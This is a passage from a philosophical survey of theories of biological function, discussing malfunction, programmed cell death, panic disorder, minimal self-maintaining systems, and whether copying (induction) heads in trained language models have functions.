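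Garson concedes that a theory can avoid history. On Bence Nanay's theory, for example, a trait's function depends on what it does in nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have been. But critics have pointed out that this theory would make most Pacific Islanders' inability to digest milk sugar a malfunction, which is not how biologists think of it. Garson's title is a little too strong, because he has examined the leading theories one by one and has not shown that every acceptable theory must be historical.

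He mentions organizational theories only to note that some of them, including McLaughlin's, are historical. The others may avoid the problem because they do not have to explain failure by what is typical. If every lion's heart seized up at once, the lions' cells would still need circulating blood, whatever had happened in the past, so something would be going wrong even though it was happening to every lion.

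Without history, it is harder to explain why the *heart* is the part that is failing. The cells need circulation, but that does not determine which part is supposed to provide it. We could say that the heart provided it until a moment ago, or that hearts usually do, but the first is a fact about the past and the second is open to Garson's argument about what is typical. Bickhard answered that the blood will not move unless something in the heart's position pumps it, and a part's position is a fact about the present. But a lump of scar tissue in the same position would not pump either, and we would not say that it had failed to do its job.

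A forward-looking theory must also specify the circumstances in which a part would help to maintain itself. If these are the circumstances in which such animals normally live, Garson's point about natural habitats applies to the theory as well.

### Cells that take themselves apart

Holt's doctoral thesis argues that the organizational account cannot explain the function of the cell components that carry out *apoptosis*, or programmed cell death. Unlike sperm, these components work by destroying the cell they are part of.

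The main example is the enzyme caspase-3. A healthy cell contains another enzyme, CAD, that can cut up the cell's DNA, but a protein, ICAD, blocks it. When the cell receives a signal to die, caspase-3 becomes active and cuts ICAD, which releases CAD to break up the DNA. Caspase-3 also helps divide the cell into small packages, which other cells consume. About ten billion cells in an adult human die this way every day, a process called apoptosis. Apoptosis removes the cells between an embryo's fingers, for instance, and destroys cells with damaged DNA before they can form tumours.

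Holt gives organizational theorists good reasons to accept that caspase-3 has a function, though they could deny it. A cell in apoptosis dies in an orderly and predictable way, whereas a cell that dies of an injury swells and leaks. Biologists say that caspase-3 cuts ICAD *in order to* release CAD. They also say that something has gone wrong when damage to the p53 gene stops cells from dying as they should.

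The function cannot be to maintain the cell, so it would have to be to maintain the body. Holt sees three problems with this:

- Montévil and Mossio hold that a single cell has too little effect on the body to act as a constraint at that level. Only large groups of cells can, so one enzyme in one cell certainly cannot.
- The enzyme does not help to maintain itself, since it destroys itself along with the cell.
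- If caspase-3 works for the body, it is unclear why the parts of a cell that keep the cell alive do not also work for the body. Every function in the cell might then turn out to be a function for the body.

Holt considers treating all the caspase-3 in a body as a single trait and concludes that this would not help, because the enzyme would still destroy itself. This seems too quick, because when some cells die, the caspase-3 in other cells survives and the body stays alive to make more. Someone who already accepts that the semen of a father and a son is one trait could also treat the body's caspase-3 as one. But doing so would be just as odd, and it would not solve the third problem, which resembles Artiga and Martínez's argument about hearts.

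*Morir para vivir* ("Dying to Live"), by Campero, Favre and Saborido, stays within the organizational approach and treats cell death as a regulatory process. This helps explain why a body would need cells that can die. By itself, it does not explain how an enzyme could have a function by contributing to its own maintenance, as the account requires.

Holt concludes that the organizational account should adopt Delancey's two kinds of function. If caspase-3 destroys a cell that would have grown into a fatal tumour, the body survives and later makes more caspase-3, so the enzyme has a self-reproducing function. Holt admits that this gives up the causal loop the account was based on. One enzyme helps to produce another of the same type, and the type maintains itself only in a metaphorical sense.

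The loss affects the explanation that a function was supposed to provide. In Delancey's definition, an enzyme's effect helps to explain why a *later* enzyme exists, but not why the first one does. Explaining that would require mentioning earlier enzymes of the same type that kept this body or its ancestors alive by doing the same thing.

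## Malfunction and the charge that too much gets a function, 2015 to 2025

Sperm and self-destructing cells were awkward for the organizational account because they have functions without helping to maintain themselves. A stopped heart raises a more basic problem. If a part has a function only while it contributes to the body's upkeep, a stopped heart has no function and so isn't failing at anything, although it clearly is. *Organizational accounts of malfunction* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes the general difficulty. If being alive is all that counts, every part functions while you live and none does once you are dead, so nothing can go wrong short of death. A theory with no room for failure also loses much of the point of talking about functions. A planet whose orbit becomes unstable hasn't malfunctioned, and if the same were true of hearts that stop, the word "function" would add nothing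 to a description of what hearts do.

The account also faces the opposite charge, that it gives functions to things that have none.

### The stopped heart

Mossio and colleagues answered the malfunction problem briefly in 2009 by assigning functions to types of trait, so a particular heart can belong to a type that has a function without performing that function. A trait is dysfunctional if the body produces and maintains it but it does not contribute adequately to the body's organization. The standard depends on the regime of self-maintenance, which is one of the ways a given kind of organism can stay alive. Hearts pump in every regime available to humans, so a human heart that does not pump is dysfunctional.

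This is the right verdict, but it is unclear where the standard comes from. Mossio and colleagues require the individual's current organization to belong to some regime in which the part has its function, and a body whose heart has stopped is no longer maintaining itself in any regime. They could reply that it was doing so a minute ago, or that other people's hearts still pump. But they would then be relying on the past or on what is typical, and their account was meant to need neither. The account also has to distinguish a broken part from an obsolete one. If selection once favoured a trait for something it no longer does, Mossio and colleagues say only that the trait *had* a function, but a stopped heart also no longer does what it once did.

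Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, look instead at how the body reacts. On their account, a part malfunctions when four conditions hold:

- The organism's organization presupposes that the part will have a certain effect, within a certain range.
- Something prevents the part from working within that range.
- The organism's regulatory system reacts to the failure.
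- The reaction does not fully make up for it.

They took the idea of presupposition from Christensen and Bickhard, and added that the regulatory system sets the range.

One of Saborido and Moreno's examples is aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which the heart pumps blood to the body. A healthy valve has an opening of 3 to 4 square centimetres, and blood flow barely changes until the opening shrinks to about a third of its normal size. After that, the heart has to push harder. The pressure difference across the valve may be 10 to 15 millimetres of mercury when the opening is about 1.4 square centimetres, and 70 when it is 0.6. The heart's muscular wall thickens in response, which can keep the flow normal for years. On their account, the valve malfunctions only when the thickening no longer makes up for the narrowing.

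They present this as an advantage over Boorse's statistical theory, which needs a cutoff for how far below average a part must perform before it counts as diseased. On their account, the body's own response determines that cutoff. But it is odd to say that nothing is malfunctioning while the heart remodels itself to cope with a bad valve.

A stopped heart meets the four conditions, because the body's reflexes react briefly without making up for the loss. But requiring this reaction seems wrong. If a poison had already disabled those reflexes, the heart would not count as malfunctioning, although the patient would be no better off.

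Moreno and Mossio's book of the same year, which Barandiaran quotes, is stricter still. It treats malfunctions as a subset of functions. A malfunctioning part still does what the body needs in one regime but cannot switch when regulation requires another. A coronary artery, for example, may be adequate at rest but unable to widen when danger makes the heart beat faster. A heart that has stopped does nothing the body needs in any regime, so it would have no function rather than a malfunction.

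Barandiaran objects that this leaves out other common failures. On this account, an artery that restricts flow even at rest would not be malfunctioning, nor would a nervous system that failed to signal stress, unless some further regulator oversaw it. Most regulation is also gradual. Hearts, for example, speed up and slow down all day without switching between states of rest and stress.

Bickhard's notion of presupposition handles the stopped heart more simply. The cells still need blood, so pumping is still the heart's function, whether or not anything reacts. But Christensen concluded from this in 2012 that the dysfunction belongs to the whole pattern of dependence, not to the heart alone, and that it goes away if someone connects an artificial heart. Barandiaran, who quotes the passage, points out that this makes it hard to understand ordinary remarks, such as that a patient relies on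 a pacemaker because the heart is dysfunctional.

### What a body needs at each moment

Barandiaran's alternative allows for degrees. An organism's state is *viable* if it could stay alive indefinitely under stable conditions, *precarious* if it will die unless something changes, and *terminal* if no change can save it. For each precarious state, the *normative field* specifies the smallest steady change that would prevent death.

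Suppose an animal burns 10 units of food an hour but eats only 6, so its reserves *R* are falling by 4 an hour. It then raises its hourly intake by *k* units every hour. After *t* hours its reserves are *R* − 4*t* + *kt*²/2. They reach their lowest point, *R* − 8/*k*, at *t* = 4/*k*, when intake catches up with consumption. The animal survives only if *k* is greater than 8/*R*. With 80 units in reserve, it has to raise its intake by just over 0.1 every hour, and with 20 units by just over 0.4. If it cannot raise its intake by more than 0.8 every hour, its state is terminal once its reserves have fallen to 10.

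A trait functions properly when what it does moves the organism in the required direction fast enough. Barandiaran distinguishes three ways of falling short, which for an animal with 20 units left would be as follows:

- *Subfunction.* The animal eats more, but raises its intake by only 0.2 every hour. It starves in just under six hours instead of five.
- *Malfunction.* It eats less, or changes its intake at random.
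- *Nonfunction.* Its intake stays the same.

By this classification, a heart that beats too weakly during exercise is subfunctional, one that slows down when the muscles need more blood is malfunctional, and one that has stopped is nonfunctional. Inactivity is not always a failure, since a well-fed animal need not look for food. A stopped heart is a failure because the body needs it to beat, even if no reflex responds.

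The normative field shows that too little blood is flowing, but not which part is malfunctioning. Barandiaran suggests working backwards from the shortage and asking, for each part, whether a change within its realistic range would meet the need. If a cell is starving, this could show whether its membrane is taking in food too slowly or the cell is failing to swim to food. The cause may also lie further back, for instance if the cell lacks an enzyme that would neutralize something blocking the membrane's channels.

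This works best for parts that could perform better than they do. A heart that has stopped because it lacks an electrical signal could still pump, so the search would find it. But if most of its muscle has died, pumping is outside its range, just as it is outside the liver's. To identify the heart as the faulty part, we would have to use the range of a healthy heart, which again means comparing it with other hearts or with its own past.

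Barandiaran's discussion of kidneys suggests another way to identify which part is malfunctioning. When one kidney fails, the other grows and filters more, so the blood may stay clean for years. The damaged kidney is still dysfunctional, because the rest of the body is arranged in a way that needs two. Blood vessels and a ureter still serve the failed kidney, and the overworked one gradually scars. The great vessels likewise lead to the heart. This is a fact about the present but, like Bickhard's appeal to the heart's position, it shows only where the pumping has to happen, not which tissue has the function of pumping.

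Barandiaran also gives up Christensen and Bickhard's objection that functions, as selected-effects theories define them, have no effects. In Barandiaran's view, the heart's actual pumping has effects, not its function as such. That seems correct, but it removes one reason for basing functions on present organization rather than history.

### Panic disorder

Boorse had used a leaking hose and obesity to show that a thing can perpetuate itself without having a function. Organizational theorists accept this and add conditions to exclude such cases, so Garson calls their views "persistence-plus" theories. In 2017 Garson argued that the added conditions fail, whether a theory defines function by the past, the future or a timeless pattern. His main example is panic disorder.

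People with panic disorder have recurring attacks of sudden, intense fear. In the 1980s the therapist David Clark proposed that an attack begins when someone misinterprets a bodily sensation. For example, someone feels light-headed in a yoga posture, takes this as a sign of a heart attack, and becomes frightened and alert to further sensations, which frighten them too. One attack makes another more likely, because someone who dreads a second attack watches their body more closely and notices more to worry about. They may also give up yoga, and so never discover that the posture was harmless. Some researchers think that difficulty tolerating uncertainty also helps keep the disorder going.

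The panic disorder example targets two versions of the theory. Schlosser had required that a trait be able to bring about its own continuation by different routes, and panic disorder has several. Mossio and colleagues had required differentiated parts, which panic disorder also has, since vigilance leads to misinterpretation, false beliefs lead to avoidance, and the attacks reinforce both. Yet it seems wrong to say that panic attacks are *for* making people vigilant. Garson adds that this judgment has support beyond philosophers' intuition, because researchers almost universally describe panic disorder as involving dysfunction.

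One might answer that Mossio and colleagues require the parts to be "localizable", and that beliefs are not. Garson replies that some neural mechanism presumably underlies each belief or habit, even if the mechanisms differ between people. This is plausible, though a mechanism spread over much of the brain would not be localizable in the way a cell membrane is.

The stricter 2015 definition of closure makes the case harder to judge. A false belief could be a constraint, because it channels a person's reaction to a sensation and stays much the same while doing so, and a habit of vigilance could be one too. But closure requires each constraint to depend directly on another, and vigilance strengthens the belief only through an attack. Whether this counts as one step or two depends on how finely one describes the process, which was also the difficulty with the candle.

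Garson's objection to McLaughlin is different, because McLaughlin requires a function to benefit the system. McLaughlin follows Marc Bedau, who described clay crystals that copy themselves with variations, some of which spread faster than others. Bedau denied that the crystals have functions, despite the resemblance to natural selection, because nothing can be good or bad for a crystal. Garson argues that McLaughlin does not properly explain what makes something good for a system, and doubts that anyone could do so in the value-free terms that many philosophers expect of a scientific theory of function.

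This criticism is a little unfair to McLaughlin, who did derive an organism's good from its activity of re-producing itself. But if re-producing itself is enough to give something a good, panic disorder may also have a good that its parts serve. If it is not enough, McLaughlin still has to give the explanation Garson asks for.

### Restricting functions, or accepting more of them

One way to exclude panic disorder is to require that a function contribute to the whole organism, since panic attacks do not usually help people survive or reproduce. Garson objects that this goes against the point of the organizational account, which was meant to describe self-maintaining systems in general. Saborido and colleagues allow that parts of an ecosystem can have functions by helping to maintain it, and Mossio and colleagues had already suggested that whole organisms might be functional parts of ecological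 systems. If only contributions to organisms count, pollinating a meadow is not a function of the bees that live there, however much the meadow depends on them. The account would also lose its explanation of how sperm have a function, since that explanation relied on a system that outlasts any one organism.

A less arbitrary restriction would require a system to produce its own parts. A tumour makes new tumour cells, but panic disorder only keeps the nerve cells involved in a certain condition, while the body builds and feeds them. However, Mossio and Saborido had already weakened this requirement in 2016, and vigilance and false beliefs can meet the weaker version.

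The alternative is to accept that the parts of panic disorder have functions for the disorder, though not for the person. This is less strange than it sounds, because parts of viruses have functions although they harm the host, and Garson agrees that parts of tumours do too.

But Garson's reason for accepting functions in tumours does not extend to panic disorder. Cancer cells vary, and those that evade the immune system or resist treatment leave more descendants. Melanomas, for example, can change which proteins they produce during immune therapy and become more resistant to it. Garson concludes that tumours undergo a kind of natural selection inside the body and acquire real adaptations. Panic disorder, as far as anyone knows, only perpetuates itself. Garson would be inclined to change his mind if panic disorder turned out to vary in ways that helped it withstand new therapies.

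An organizational theorist need not agree that selection is what matters here, and it may be more useful to ask what would count as failure. If a tumour's defences against the immune system break down, we can easily say they have failed, at least from the tumour's side. But if someone goes back to yoga and stops believing it is dangerous, it is strange to say the belief has failed at its job. This contrast supports Garson, although we may judge the cases differently only because tumours are made of living cells.

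Selected-effects theories can run into similar trouble. The brain produces more connections between nerve cells than it needs and sheds the less useful ones. Some selected-effects theorists count this as a form of selection. If they are right, a connection strengthened by a drug's rewards may have the function of making someone seek the drug. When seeking the drug undermines a capacity for self-control that evolution favoured, the connection's effect would be both a function and a dysfunction.

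### Regular contributions to an organism's goals

In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini define a function as a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Panic disorder has no function on this definition because panic attacks do not regularly contribute to any of these goals. Sperm contribute to reproduction, and a goose's calls to its young count as helping others, so explaining their functions does not require a system that lasts for generations.

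The word "regular" is meant to exclude flukes. Suppose a headache sends someone to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. The headache has saved a life, but headaches are not for saving people from bombs. However, regularity does not exclude every accident. Barandiaran imagines a farmer who unconsciously gives more food to brown-eyed rabbits because their eyes remind her of an old girlfriend. On that farm, brown eyes regularly help rabbits to survive. Barandiaran would deny that this is their function, because the rest of the rabbit does not presuppose it. But the rabbit's gut does depend on food, and the eyes bring some of it, so this answer is not entirely secure.

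On Dong and Piccinini's view, a part malfunctions when it fails to contribute at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Digestion can slow down during hard exercise without malfunctioning, because the muscles need blood more urgently. A stopped heart is malfunctioning, because hearts regularly keep animals alive by pumping. Piccinini's later post in *Function Drives Structural Development* specifies that the contributions are regular within certain classes of organism in a population.

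This gives a clear reason to attribute the failure to the heart, since hearts are the parts that usually pump. Such a reason was hard to give under the organizational accounts. The disadvantage, as with Boorse's theory, is that if every heart failed at once, one would have to look to the past to say that anything was wrong.

New traits are another difficulty. Dong and Piccinini say that if a mutation enables a bacterium to digest a new kind of sugar, the trait has that function immediately. But at first only one bacterium has the trait, so "regular" would have to mean that the trait works reliably in that one cell rather than across a population.

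Dong and Piccinini consider their view mostly compatible with the organizational account, and suggest that the latter may be one component of it, because self-maintenance amounts to survival and development. But organizational theorists wanted self-maintenance to explain both why the heart is there and why it ought to pump. Dong and Piccinini's list of goals explains neither unless something makes these the right goals. They say that populations must pursue these goals to continue existing. That seems to make persistence the basis of the norm, though it is the persistence of a population, since an individual can live a long life without reproducing or helping anyone.

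### How little organization could support a norm?

Work on much simpler systems is relevant to how much organization a system needs to have norms. Three influential models differ on whether a norm merely applies to a system or also guides what it does. For example, high levels of radiation are bad for people, so a norm of avoiding them applies, but people cannot sense radiation, so the norm does not guide what they do unless they have instruments.

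The *autopoietic* model takes its name from Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for a network of processes that produces its own components. In a version that Barandiaran first built with Matthew Egbert in 2014, a simulated cell contains chemicals that decay unless food replaces them. When the food concentration is below about 4, the chemicals always run out and the cell dies. Above that level, a cell with enough of the chemicals settles into a steady living state, while one with too few still dies. The cell's own chemistry therefore determines how much food it needs. The cell also swims toward food, but Barandiaran and Egbert added this ability separately, and the chemistry does not control it. A self-producing network may be enough for a norm to apply to the cell, but for the cell to follow the norm, the state of the network would also have to affect how the cell swims.

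The *thermodynamic* model is a real experiment with metal beads in a dish of oil. When researchers apply about 26,000 volts, the beads join into a branching tree in less than a minute. The tree repairs itself, moves toward sources of charge and changes shape to get past obstacles. The current that forms the tree also moves it, so there are no separate chemistry and steering to connect. If this is enough for a norm, norms need very little organization.

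But the tree may not be acting to preserve itself. It tends to change in ways that make the system produce entropy faster, which roughly means dissipating electrical energy faster. In this dish, faster dissipation also happens to keep the tree together, partly because of the voltage, oil and container the researchers chose. To have a norm of its own, the tree would plausibly need some control over the conditions that make faster dissipation good for it.

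Terrence Deacon's *autogen* is a proposed chemical system that would have such control. It combines two processes. In one, molecules speed up each other's formation. In the other, molecules assemble into a shell, as the proteins of a virus do. The first process also makes the shell's molecules, and the shell keeps the first process's molecules from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the reactions start again and help rebuild it. Either process would run itself out alone, but each stops the other before this happens.

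García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, defends Deacon's approach and argues that the requirements of organizational theories are too weak. Molecules that merely speed up each other's formation fit the definition of autopoiesis, although they have no purposes, and closure of constraints does not identify anything that benefits from a system's work. García-Valdecasas also argues that self-organizing systems use up energy and materials as fast as they can, and so undermine the conditions they depend on. On this view, a norm requires processes that prevent each other from doing this and together form an individual that benefits.

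The disagreement about organization may be smaller than it looks, because Mossio and colleagues had also held that self-copying molecules have no functions until some of them begin to make a membrane. The autogen also may not solve the problem of benefit. Rebuilding the shell preserves the autogen, but this benefits the autogen only if being preserved is good for it. Holt found the same step missing in McLaughlin's account of organisms.

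Unlike a bacterium, or even the tree of beads, the autogen does not move toward better conditions while it is intact, though it can rebuild itself after damage. If following a norm means responding to what is better or worse, and not only recovering from damage, the autogen would need a further ability to respond in this way.

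## Whether a trained network's parts have functions, 2023 to 2026

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, often has to repeat something from earlier in a text. If a story has introduced someone called Ilse Varga and the word "Ilse" comes up again, the next word is probably "Varga", even if that name never occurred in the training text. Researchers have found the parts of the network that do this repeating and know a good deal about how they work, so these parts are a good test of what each theory of function implies about trained networks.

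### A head that copies

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. It contains many sets of weights called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head calculates how relevant each earlier token is and brings forward information from the most relevant ones.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of heads, in different layers of the network, that together continue a repeated pattern. In the story about Ilse Varga, they work as follows:

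1. The head in the earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. The position of "Varga" now carries the information that "Ilse" came just before.
2. When the text reaches "Ilse" again, the head in the later layer gives most weight to positions that carry this information. It brings "Varga" forward, which makes "Varga" more probable as the next token.

Researchers call the later head an induction head, but "copying head" is a plainer name. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that ordinary attention heads come to work this way during standard training, without anyone designing them to. The copying takes two layers because at first nothing at the position of "Varga" connects it with the second "Ilse".

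Cummins's causal-role theory applies easily here, because it requires only that a part help to explain something the whole system can do. Researchers test what copying heads contribute to a model's abilities by removing them and seeing what changes. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that without the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. These heads were vital for copying nonsense, which has no meaning to paraphrase. Other heads, which copied whole words by their meaning, were responsible for tasks such as translating a word.

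Copying has a causal-role function relative to an explanation of how models repeat text exactly. It is less clear how much copying explains models' general ability to learn from examples in a prompt. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), the early evidence came from models with one to three layers. These models became better at using earlier text at about the time copying heads appeared, and worse when researchers removed the heads. The paper also tests a rival explanation, which credits heads that seem to carry a compact summary of the task. A causal-role theorist can accept either result, because a head can have a function relative to one explanation and not another.

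### While training continues

On the organizational account, the head has a function only if it helps maintain a system's organization, the organization in turn produces and maintains the head, and the system has distinct parts that contribute in different ways. The network comes close to meeting these conditions during training.

Suppose, to simplify, that a single weight *s* sets how strongly the head copies, and that the right token has only one rival. The model gives the right token a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and the loss is −log *p*. The derivative of the loss with respect to *s* is −(1 − *p*), so with a step size of 1, each training step raises *s* by 1 − *p*. When *s* is 0, the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the next step raises *s* by 0.5.

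Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it shrinks *s* by 1% per step, *s* settles where 1 − *p* equals 0.01*s*, with *s* at about 3.4 and *p* at about 0.97. If repeated names then disappeared from the training text, only the shrinking would remain. *s* would halve about every 69 steps, and the head would weaken as an unused muscle does.

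While training continues, copying helps to keep the copying head in existence. Training also strengthens the earlier head's tendency to pass on the previous token, partly because the copying head uses that information, and it strengthens the copying head only because the information is there to use. If either head stopped doing its part, training would do less to preserve the other. This is the nearest thing in a network to the way the heart and lungs depend on each other.

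Each head's weights seem to fit Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint, something that channels a process while staying unchanged. They stay fixed while the network processes a batch of text, and they affect the calculation of how the other head's weights should change.

The network also has distinct parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) records what individual heads respond to after 8,500 training steps and after 50,000. The categories include repeated sequences, matching brackets, common phrases, and phrases with gaps.

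One might object that the training program, not the network, produces and repairs the heads. The program is separate from the network, and the heads do nothing to maintain it. This objection is not decisive, because a living cell also depends on things it does not maintain, and a constraint only has to channel a process, not power it.

A better objection is that copying helps preserve the head only because developers chose a loss that rewards correct predictions. If they reversed the sign of the loss, the same copying would cause training to dismantle the head. A heart's pumping sustains the heart because heart muscle needs blood, which nobody had to arrange. So if the copying head has a function during training, it has that function by a standard the developers supplied.

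### After training

After the developers stop training and fix the weights, copying no longer affects the head. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out in *Transforming Agency* that a model's processing leaves no trace in the model, except that the text it produces becomes part of its input.

The two heads also stop maintaining each other. If a researcher removes the earlier head, the copying head can no longer find the right token, but its weights do not change, whereas the lungs soon die when a heart stops. Nothing in the network rebuilds the missing head either, and *A Matter of Time* treats a failure to regenerate a lost part as evidence against closure. The paraphrasing that Feucht and colleagues observed came from heads that copy by meaning. These heads had already been working alongside the others and kept working after the damage, so the paraphrasing does not show that the network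 found a way around it.

The finished network still has distinct parts, but it fails the other two conditions. The head's output does not help maintain the network's organization, and the network does not maintain the head.

Bickhard's version of the theory leads to the same result more directly, because it starts with whether a thing needs a constant flow of energy to keep existing. A file of weights on a disk does not. Like a rock, it lasts until something damages it. The copy of the weights in a running computer's working memory does need energy, because the electric charges that store it leak away and circuits must renew them many times a second. But the circuits would do the same for a file of random numbers. Barandiaran and Almendros note that the hardware does not depend on what it is processing, or even on whether it is processing anything.

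One loop survives the end of training. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and copying heads can contribute to this because each repetition gives them another example to copy. The repetition then helps sustain itself, much as obesity does in Boorse's example. But the loop sustains a pattern in the text rather than the head, and it would be strange to say that the head is for sustaining that pattern.

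### Denying agency and denying function

Several works have argued, for similar reasons, that such systems are not agents. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, relies on the idea that organisms make themselves. A cell's parts produce one another, so the cell has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep producing itself. An algorithm runs on instructions, data and targets that people provide. Jaeger adds that engineers keep software as separate as possible from the hardware it runs on, whereas in a cell the two are inseparable. The enzymes that read a cell's genes are products of those genes and fold into working shapes only in conditions that the whole cell maintains.

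Jaeger grants that a computer could simulate a self-producing system, but thinks it extremely unlikely that the simulation would be alive. He also predicts limits on what algorithms will be able to do, but that is a separate matter, because a system could be extremely capable without producing itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros use three conditions for agency, which Barandiaran and others had proposed in 2009. A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all of them:

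- *Individuality.* An agent produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium makes its own membrane and chemistry. A language model depends on people for its existence and upkeep, and it is not even clear whether "the system" is the weights, the text being processed or the hardware.
- *Normativity.* An agent's own organization determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would otherwise run down. A model does not run down if it answers badly, and its loss function comes from outside.
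- *Interactional asymmetry.* An agent is the source of what it does and does not merely react. A model starts when someone gives it a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros think that models can partly meet this condition, because they respond to their own earlier output, and more so when developers connect them to tools and memory.

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, accept that memory, tools and feedback from the surroundings give AI systems some circularity. But they argue that these loops carry information and do not rebuild the things that make them possible, such as the computers, the energy supply and the training procedure.

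None of this shows that a copying head has no function. A kidney has a function without being an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a nurse caring for a hospital patient. The nurse's work benefits the patient but is not something the patient does. The patient's heart still has a function throughout, so a part can have a function in a system that is not the source of its own behaviour.

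Individuality and normativity are more relevant, since organizational theories also require self-maintenance, though only of the system to which a part belongs. A heart has a function because the body it belongs to sustains itself, even though the heart could not sustain itself outside that body. Showing that a language model does not sustain itself therefore does not settle whether it is part of a system that does.

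The critics allow for functions of some kind. Jaeger defines a machine as a mechanism on which an outside agent has imposed a purpose, and says one can usually locate particular functions in particular parts of it. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish an action from an *operation*, a sequence of events that one can interpret as a means to some end. In their view, machines perform operations whose ends somebody else defines.

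This seems right for a lawn mower, whose designer knew what each part was for. But the developers of a network wanted it to predict text well, and most of them never thought about heads that copy. Millikan's second type of function may still apply to these heads, since it covers things made by a device that itself has a function. A training program's function is to make good predictors, and it does so partly by making heads that copy. A head could then have the function of copying even though nobody planned it, and that function would ultimately come from the developers' purposes.

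### Does the material matter?

*A Matter of Time* rejects any restriction to biological material and describes its theory as "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding". The theory requires a system to regenerate the things it depends on, whatever they are made of. A language model on its own does not do this, because it neither makes nor maintains its hardware, its energy supply or its standards of success. But it could become one component of a larger system that did, and that whole system might then be an agent, though not the model by itself.

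Two other works set stricter physical requirements. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) argues that before debating whether something is alive or intelligent, one should find out whether its material can sustain the right kind of organization far from equilibrium. It proposes measuring this and rejects attributing life or mind to a pattern regardless of what carries it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which is about minds, applies the same criterion to every chemistry. A system not based on carbon could qualify if it physically built itself and made its own boundary. The paper contrasts this with "weight optimization on a static substrate".

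These positions differ less than they seem to, since none of them requires carbon and all of them would exclude a finished language model running on rented machines. Their differences do matter for the two heads that support each other during training. The heads are at least candidates if closure can hold between patterns of numbers, but not if it has to hold between physical parts that build one another, because changing the weights doesn't change the chips.

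The stricter view fits the original motive for organizational theories better, because Bickhard began with the difference between rocks and flames. But Montévil and Mossio define constraints in terms of processes and time scales, and a calculation on a chip is a physical process. Anyone excluding the two heads on principle would need to explain why rewriting a stored number does not count as producing a part.

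### The firm, its users and the machine

The most promising way to give the head a function after training is to look beyond the network to the firm that runs it. The firm charges people to use the model, and the fees pay for electricity and new chips. If the answers became useless, customers would leave and the firm would retire the model. The model's output therefore helps to keep the model in existence, even though the weights are fixed.

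The three conditions can now apply to the firm. Accurate copying helps to bring in money, because a programmer or an accountant needs names and numbers repeated exactly. The firm trained the network and keeps it running. It also has many other parts that contribute in different ways, such as its engineers and its sales staff. (A single head probably makes too little difference for anyone to notice, so it may be better to assign the function to all the copying heads together.)

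This loop is much longer than the one through which a heart helps maintain itself, but Mossio and colleagues already allow long loops in their example of the nose that holds up glasses. Holding up glasses presumably helps maintain the nose because people who see well can look after themselves more easily, which may involve other people such as an optician, an employer and a grocer.

A nose belongs to a body that would maintain it even if glasses did not exist, so holding up glasses is only a secondary function of the nose. The copying head differs because no system more basic than the firm produces and maintains it. If it has a function in the firm, that function is therefore primary.

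The function is also not for the network, because copying helps the firm, whereas a nose that holds up glasses helps the person it belongs to. On a dairy farm, a cow's milk pays for its feed, so the udder may have a function for the farm. The cow's heart has a function for the cow, and would still have it if the farm went bankrupt. If an AI firm went bankrupt and left its weights on a disk, nothing would remain for which the copying head could have a function.

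The firm's survival would also determine what counts as failure, which need not match what users want. Suppose customers keep paying for a model that repeats their mistakes. A head that copies a wrong date from a customer's question into the answer would then be performing its function.

### Does this admit too much?

The same reasoning applies to ordinary machines. If a company makes printers and rents them out, the rent helps pay for repairs, so the printers' parts have functions for the company. This is not a problem in itself, since most people would agree that printer parts have functions. Mossio and colleagues hoped their theory would eventually cover artifacts as well as organisms, though they left the details for later. But it means the copying head has a function only in the sense that a part of a rented printer does.

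Other results are harder to accept. Suppose a firm charges by the length of the answer, and a fault in one head makes the answers ramble. Customers complain but pay, and the extra income keeps the firm, the model and the faulty head going for another year. The rambling meets all three conditions, so it would have a function. The case is like Boorse's example of the leaking hose. Mossio and colleagues cannot dismiss the rambling as an accident, because they hold that an accidental contribution can be functional.

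The system's boundary is also hard to draw. The firm makes its weights but usually buys its chips and electricity. If the system is only the firm, the chip would be merely useful to it, as oxygen is to the body, while the copying head that runs on the chip would have a function, which is odd. If the system also includes the chipmaker and the power company, it should include their suppliers too, and it would eventually cover most of the economy, where almost anything that sells would have a function.

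The 2015 definition is stricter because it requires direct dependence, and Montévil and Mossio doubted that even a group of hunters and cooks would meet it. A firm, with its chain of customers, payments and purchases, seems even less likely to. *A Matter of Time* similarly warns against assuming that an institution is an agent because it is complicated and well coordinated. A factory, for example, can build robots without being autonomous. One would have to show that the institution regenerates its own constraints and has its own standard of survival.

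Firms do have something like such a standard, because they can go bankrupt. But a firm keeps going only because people decide to work for it, invest in it and buy from it. A function that depends on these decisions may be perfectly real, but it is close to the ordinary idea that a machine's parts are for whatever people use them for. (Developers have also given some AI agents budgets from which to pay their own costs, which would at least shorten the loop.)

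### Does training count as selection?

A selected-effects theorist can instead look at how the attention head came to be there. In older versions of the theory, functions belong primarily to things that reproduce, and attention heads do not reproduce. Garson defends a more general version, in which an activity is a trait's function if it led the trait to reproduce more than others in the same population *or to outlast them*. Nerve cells in the brain do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one, and so keep the piercing cry. Garson thinks both processes create new functions.

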